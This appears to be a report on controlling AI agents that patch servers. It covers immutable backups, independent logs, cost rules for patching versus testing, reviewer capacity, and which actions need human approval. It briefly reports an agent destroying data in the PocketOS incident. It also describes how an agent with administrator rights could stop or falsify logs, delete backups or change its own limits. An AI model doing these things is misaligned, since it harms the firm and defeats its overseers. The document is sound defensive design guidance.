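Anyone who inspected the update service later would find nothing wrong. After a customer's alert in June, researchers at ManageEngine, a maker of IT-management software, downloaded from the same addresses and got only clean files. They caught a malicious version on 16 July, after they had started monitoring the servers continuously.

Signatures don't help if attackers insert code before the publisher signs the software, as they did at SolarWinds. A compromised agent could also install an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw, so servers should refuse downgrades unless someone has approved a rollback. Attackers can misuse genuine software too. The AOMEI attackers installed Radmin, a commercial remote-administration tool, and used its legitimate launcher to load their own code.

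Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, but an emergency fix that the firm writes itself is delayed because a person or system outside the agent's control has to review and sign it first.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

An agent with administrator rights can erase a server and any backup the server can write to. Firms should keep copies under a separate account, in storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period, such as 30 days. The agent can then still start a backup or request a restoration, but it can't delete old copies during that period.

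Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API erased them immediately. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a deletion on a Friday afternoon that nobody noticed would become permanent on Sunday afternoon.

Backups don't undo the theft of data, and a backdoor installed before the oldest backup will be in every backup. Restoring servers also takes time. Suppose a firm can restore 20 servers at once and each takes two hours. Restoring 200 servers would take 20 hours, while restoring 3,000 would take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. Limiting how many servers the agent can reach therefore also limits how long the firm would be out of action.

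Protected backups barely slow patching unless the firm wants a fresh copy before each change. If copying a batch of 200 servers takes ten minutes, copying 50 batches adds more than eight hours to a full rollout. The firm could save time by copying only servers whose data changes often, since it can rebuild the others from a standard image.

### Independent logs

Servers should send their logs to a system where the agent can't edit or delete them. Czarniak recommends centrally logging an agent's inputs, reasoning, outputs and actions. Mondoo's co-founder wants a time-stamped record of every command and the state of the system before and after it, so that investigators don't have to ask the agent to reconstruct events. At PocketOS, such a record would have been better evidence than the agent's confession.

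An agent with administrator rights can still stop a server from sending logs or make it send false ones. The intruders at Stryker were able to hide their activity. If a server suddenly stops sending logs, the firm should treat that as an alarm. It should also compare the server's logs with those of the deployment system and the network, neither of which the agent administers.

Logs reveal damage only after it happens, so it matters how soon they are checked. If a program compares all changes with the approved list every five minutes, an uncapped agent could alter up to 250 servers before the next comparison. If a person reads the logs the next morning, the agent could already have changed all 10,000 servers, which would take it less than three and a half hours.

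Sending logs hardly delays a patch, but the firm must decide whether patching should continue when the log system fails. If it continues, an attacker can disable the logs and then act unobserved. If it stops, a broken log server can delay an urgent fix.

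## Which actions an agent should take without approval

When an agent waits for a test or for someone's approval, the flaw stays open longer, but acting at once risks an outage. A firm has to decide in advance which actions are worth the delay, because an agent that asks for approval of every action can work only as fast as people respond.

### The case for speed

Organisations are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers are known to use. They fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA officials took these figures from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The figures don't show how much of the 43 days was spent on approval.

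Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, estimated how much such delays raise a firm's odds of compromise. They collected data on more than 350 attack campaigns by 86 advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that pursue chosen targets, and worked out how firms with different update habits would have fared. A firm that waited a month to install updates had 4.9 times the odds of compromise of a firm that installed every update on release, and one that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds.

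The factor of 4.9 multiplies the odds of compromise, not the probability. If a targeted firm that updated at once had a 20% chance of compromise, its odds would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.9 gives 1.225, which is a probability of about 55%. The study estimates that a targeted firm that updates at once has a 14% to 33% chance of compromise, so updating quickly helps a great deal but does not rule it out.

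Mondoo's co-founder argues in TechRadar that attackers have a week to find a flaw left open for a week, but almost no time to find one fixed within minutes, and that layers of manual review can cancel the benefit of automation. Mondoo sells security products and would gain from wider automation, but the point about exposure is still valid.

### The case for review

Most patches are not urgent, so delaying them for review adds little risk. When CISA examined one agency's vulnerabilities, only 1% needed a patch within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update (Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026)).

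Di Tizio and colleagues' findings also support caution. A firm that installed only the 12% of updates that fixed publicly known vulnerabilities had about the same odds of compromise as one that installed every update, if both took time to test first. The data cover five Windows programs, including Flash Player, and end in 2020, before AI tools sped up the search for flaws.

Patches are also often faulty. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) traced 112 security patches from around 2000 and found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of them (18%). For half of those 20, more than 17 days passed before anyone announced a problem. An agent could install a bad patch on thousands of servers in less time than a person would take to install it on one.

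Czarniak recommends human review of AI-written code, with automatic rollback as a backup if a change fails in production. Mandiant has a commercial interest in human review, since the same article promotes its human-led threat-modelling service.

*Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023) takes the sceptical view furthest and overstates it by concluding that "software updates are not the answer" to the question of how to get more security. Its comparison assumes that a careful firm spends a month testing each update, and that delay removes the benefit of updating. If an agent could shorten the tests to a day, the firm would recover much of that benefit.

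### A rule for patching now or testing first

Beattie and colleagues proposed that an administrator should patch as soon as:

Chance the patch fails × cost of recovery + cost of installing ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of the break-in

In their model, the risk of installing a bad patch falls over time as other users discover the faults, while the risk of a break-in rises. They suggested patching after 10 or 30 days, and joked in a footnote that this would work less well if everyone did it, because nobody would be left to discover the faults. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later modelled the same choice as a trade-off between confidentiality and availability. Ten days is now too long to wait for the most dangerous flaws, but weighing the risk of a bad patch against the risk of a break-in is still useful.

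An agent often has to choose between installing a patch now and testing it first. Testing reduces the chance of breakage but seldom removes it. The expected costs are:

Patch now = chance of breakage without testing × loss from breakage

Test first = hourly chance of compromise × hours of delay × loss from compromise + chance of breakage after testing × loss from breakage

The cost of installing the patch drops out because the firm pays it either way. The agent should therefore patch now if:

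Hourly chance of compromise × hours of delay × loss from compromise > reduction in the chance of breakage from testing × loss from breakage

In another invented example, a break-in at the same firm would cost $5 million, more than in the earlier ones, and an outage would cost $1 million. Testing takes 24 hours and lowers the chance of an outage from 5% to 1%.

| Hourly chance of compromise | Expected cost of a 24-hour delay | Expected saving from testing | Decision |
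|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 × 24 × $5,000,000 = $120,000 | 0.04 × $1,000,000 = $40,000 | Patch now |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 × 24 × $5,000,000 = $12,000 | $40,000 | Test first |

The rule also sets a time limit for a test. At 0.1% an hour, each hour of delay costs $5,000, so a test that saves $40,000 is worth running if it takes less than eight hours. At 0.01% an hour, the limit is 80 hours.

Multiplying the hourly chance by the number of hours approximates the total chance well only when that chance is small. At 0.1% per hour, it gives 2.4% for 24 hours, close to the exact figure of 2.37% (1 − 0.999²⁴). For 30 days it gives 72%, but the exact figure is 51%, so the firm should use the exact formula for long delays.

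### How a wrong exploitability estimate affects deployment

The hourly chance of compromise depends on whether the flaw is exploitable, so a triage mistake can lead to a deployment mistake. Suppose the order server's flaw is certainly exploitable and the true hourly chance of compromise is 0.1%. If the agent thinks the flaw is only 10% likely to be exploitable, it will estimate the hourly chance at 0.01% and test before deploying. The firm then bears an expected cost of $120,000 to save $40,000, a net loss of $80,000.

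The opposite mistake, overestimating the chance of exploitation, costs less here. If the true hourly chance is 0.01% and the agent uses 0.1%, it patches at once and gives up a $40,000 saving to avoid a $12,000 cost, a net loss of $28,000. If the agent wrongly concludes that the flaw is not exploitable, it treats the hourly chance as zero and never proposes a patch, so no deployment check will correct the error.

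Beattie and colleagues stress that the chance of a break-in varies by site and that each administrator has to estimate it for their own. A precise figure from an agent is therefore suspect, and a range better reflects the uncertainty. In the example, the decision changes at about 0.033% an hour. If the agent can say only that the chance is between 0.01% and 0.1%, the rule can't determine what to do, and a person should decide.

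### Blocking the attack while testing

The agent may have options other than rushing a patch or leaving a server exposed. Under CISA's directive, agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous systems, disable them or take them off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*).

Suppose a compensating control would stop 90% of attacks on the order server. The hourly chance of a successful attack falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and a day's delay for testing costs $12,000 instead of $120,000. Patching now would cost $40,000 in extra breakage risk, so testing behind the control is the best option if the control costs less than $28,000. Turning off a minor feature for a day would easily cost less than that, but taking the whole shop offline probably would not, since that is the outage the firm is trying to avoid.

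Federal deadlines used to average two to three weeks. CISA's Chris Butera told reporters that the agency chose three days rather than 24 hours because it wanted a deadline that agencies could meet. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can manage even three days (Federal News Network). The timelines become binding in December 2026, so there is no record yet of whether agencies can meet them.

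### AgenticVM and its approval gate

*Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticVM, a system that takes findings from detection to a recommended fix and leaves people to make the fix. It divides the work among six agents, most of which don't use a language model.

| Agent | Method | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fixed parsers, and a language model for unusual formats | Reads scanner reports |
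| Assessment | Fixed rules | Checks whether each finding is relevant to the project |
| Prediction | A trained text classifier | Fills in missing CVSS answers |
| Integration | Fixed rules | Merges the results and checks that no field is missing |
| Prioritisation | Fixed rules | Keeps flaws that score at least 7.0 and sorts them by severity |
| Recommendation | A language model | Writes advice for an analyst |

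The researchers trained the classifier on about 136,000 vulnerability records and tested it on about 17,000. It averaged 89.3% accuracy across the eight CVSS metrics, ranging from 83% for privileges required to 94% for attack complexity. If the errors were independent, it would get all eight metrics right for only about 40% of vulnerabilities.

The team then ran the whole system on scanner reports for three open-source applications and on a small artificial report. In the best-known result, the system cut 3,983 findings for an application called Train Ticket to 82, a 98% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from merging duplicates, because the findings concerned only 155 different CVEs. The severity threshold removed 73 of those CVEs. It could also remove a dangerous flaw, since a flaw that scores 6.9 drops out of the priority queue even if the KEV catalogue lists it.

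These runs barely test the classifier, because only two CVEs, both in the artificial report, needed a predicted score. They also give little reason to trust the system's priorities, because its decisions on Online Boutique, a demonstration shop, matched the reference triage decisions only about 30% of the time. Arifin and colleagues say this figure is useful mainly for comparing versions of the system. They also report inconsistent counts for the shop, with 118 findings reduced to 17 in one place and 32 reduced to 6 in another.

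AgenticVM has four safeguards:

- It checks that parsed scanner reports fit a fixed format and falls back on review if they don't.
- It flags CVSS predictions in which the classifier has low confidence.
- It bases its advice on retrieved sources and requires a person's approval for destructive actions or changes that affect production.
- It checks records for missing mandatory fields.

Arifin and colleagues report that these controls kept errors contained without blocking the work. But AgenticVM never installed a patch in the evaluation, so the approval gate had no destructive action to stop. A language model wrote 178 of the 185 recommendations, but the team didn't measure whether the fixes worked or study how reviewers would respond to them. It leaves sandbox tests, staged rollouts and research on when people override the system for future work.

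### How many patches people can approve

Suppose the invented firm has five reviewers who take ten minutes per patch and work seven hours a day. Their daily capacity is:

5 × 7 × 60 / 10 = 210 patches

If the agent proposed a patch for each of the 1,000 open findings, the reviewers would need nearly five working days to review them. If it then proposed 300 a day, the queue would grow by 90 a day. After 20 working days, 1,800 patches would be waiting, and a new one would wait almost nine working days for review unless someone moved it up the queue.

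Urgent patches also arrive when nobody is at work. A patch proposed just after the reviewers leave waits 17 hours. At 0.1% an hour, the expected cost of that wait is $85,000.

Agents could shorten or lengthen the queue. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that agents may help developers produce patches and tests more quickly, but that maintainers may need extra rounds of review and revision. It adds that earlier research doesn't establish which effect is larger.

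### How well people review them

Ten minutes may be too short for a proper review. The experts who checked Claude Code's AIxCC patches took about 45 minutes per case. At that pace, the firm's five reviewers could review only 46 patches a day.

Reviewers caught mistakes in P2Patch's patches that tests had missed, but reviewers also overlooked the Android audio-driver bug, and developers routinely accept security prompts. None of these cases shows how many bad patches a reviewer would catch late in a day with 210 to review. Czarniak plausibly warns that checking every alert by hand leads to burnout or alarm fatigue, but offers no data.

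To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 10% of the proposed patches are bad, and reviewers catch half of the bad ones if they spend ten minutes per patch and 90% if they spend 45.

| Time per patch | Reviewed a day | Bad patches among them | Bad patches approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 210 | 21 | 10 or 11 |
| 45 minutes | 46 | 4 or 5 | Fewer than 1 |

The slower review lets through far fewer bad patches but leaves 164 patches waiting. The firm would do better to spend the 45 minutes on the changes that could do the most harm and let the agent make the safest ones without approval.

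Approval is a kind of test, so the deployment rule also applies to it. Suppose an untested patch has a 5% chance of causing the $1 million outage, and a quick review would catch one in five such patches. The review lowers the chance of an outage by one percentage point, which saves $10,000 on average. That justifies a delay of up to two hours if the risk of exploitation is 0.1% an hour, or 20 hours if it is 0.01%. Waiting overnight for approval therefore makes sense only for the less urgent flaw.

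The firm can measure its reviewers by planting known bad patches in the queue, as long as the deployment system refuses to install them. If reviewers approved 20 of 50 planted patches, they would be catching about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) advises organisations to measure how long a critical patch takes to reach every affected machine, and to separate safeguards that matter from bureaucratic inertia. If nobody has rejected a patch at an approval step for a year, planted patches can show whether the proposals were good or the reviewers weren't checking them.

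To judge a proposed change, reviewers also need more information than a prompt like "Install update?" gives them. Mondoo's co-founder recommends a change plan that lists the vulnerability, the affected machines, the evidence that the flaw is exploitable on them, the exact commands, the likely disruption and the steps for reversing the change.

Czarniak suggests automatically discarding a finding if the agent's exploit fails in a sandbox, to save reviewers' time. Moving the finding down the queue instead would save nearly as much time and be safer, because a failed exploit is weak evidence that the vulnerability isn't real.

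### Sorting actions by the harm they could do

Whether an agent needs approval for an action depends on how reversible the action is, how many systems it affects, and how good the evidence is. If a bad change is reversible, the firm can undo it before it does much damage. The damage grows with the number of systems affected. The firm can trust the agent's estimate of the risk more when the evidence is better.

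| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Systems affected | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank findings, draft a patch or reopen a finding | Yes | None | The agent |
| Install a routine update on a test machine | Yes | One | The agent |
| Switch on a firewall rule that the firm has already tested | Yes, within minutes | One service | The agent, which then tells a person |
| Install a signed patch on a small first group | Yes, if someone has tested the rollback | Up to a fixed limit | The agent, if good evidence and the deployment rule favour speed |
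| Extend that patch to the remaining servers | Slowly | Thousands | A person, after seeing the first group's results |
| Close a finding as "not affected" | Yes, but only if someone notices the mistake | One or many | The agent if a separate program confirms that the component is absent, otherwise a person |
| Remove a compensating control | Yes, but not a break-in that follows | Every system behind it | A person |
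| Delete data or convert a database | Often not | Any number | A person |
| Change the agent's own permissions or limits | Not reliably | Potentially all | A person, using an account the agent can't reach |

An agent needs strong evidence to close a finding, even though closing it changes nothing on any server, because wrong dismissals tend to go unnoticed. It can reopen a finding on weak evidence, since a mistake there wastes some work at most.

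The firm can give the agent more authority as its record grows, for example after 300 changes of one kind without a failure. The record should restart when the model changes. Czarniak recommends pinning the agent to a fixed model version, because an unannounced update from the provider could otherwise change the agent's behaviour after the firm has decided to trust it.

### Three findings at the invented firm

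The invented firm's agent proposes an action for each of three findings.

| | Order system | Customer database | Standard server image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A PHP flaw that attackers are using | A database flaw that only internal machines can reach | An image-library flaw |
| Proposed action | Install the vendor's signed patch | Install an upgrade that converts the data to a new format | Close the finding as "not affected" |
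| Reversible? | Yes, the firm has tested the rollback | Only by restoring a backup | Yes, if someone notices |
| Systems affected | 10 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Evidence | A KEV listing and an exploit that works on a copy of the server | The vendor's advisory | A text search that found no call to the faulty function |
| Decision | The agent acts alone | A person approves after testing | The finding stays open |

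The order system has a 0.1% chance of being compromised each hour, so waiting a day would cost $120,000 to save $40,000. The agent patches one of the ten servers, checks that it completes orders, and then patches the others one at a time. A bad patch would then probably stop a tenth of the order capacity rather than all of it, which strengthens the case for patching immediately. If nobody had tested the rollback, the agent would instead switch on a prepared firewall rule and call a person.

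With a 0.01% chance of attack each hour, delaying the customer database's upgrade by a day has an expected cost of $12,000, so testing first is better even if a failed upgrade would cost only $1 million. It could cost far more, because the firm would lose any data that arrived after the last backup. The finding affects just one machine and the evidence is good, but the agent still needs approval because the firm can't easily undo the conversion. If attackers started using the flaw, the agent could block all but the essential machines from the database while a person decided whether to approve the upgrade.

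The firm builds 3,000 of its servers from the standard image, so a wrong verdict that the flaw can't be exploited would leave all of them vulnerable. The evidence is weak because a text search can miss indirect calls. The agent can schedule the patch for the next regular update without deciding whether the flaw is exploitable. If the firm wants to skip the patch, an analyst should check the verdict first. That check would take half an hour and cover all 3,000 servers.
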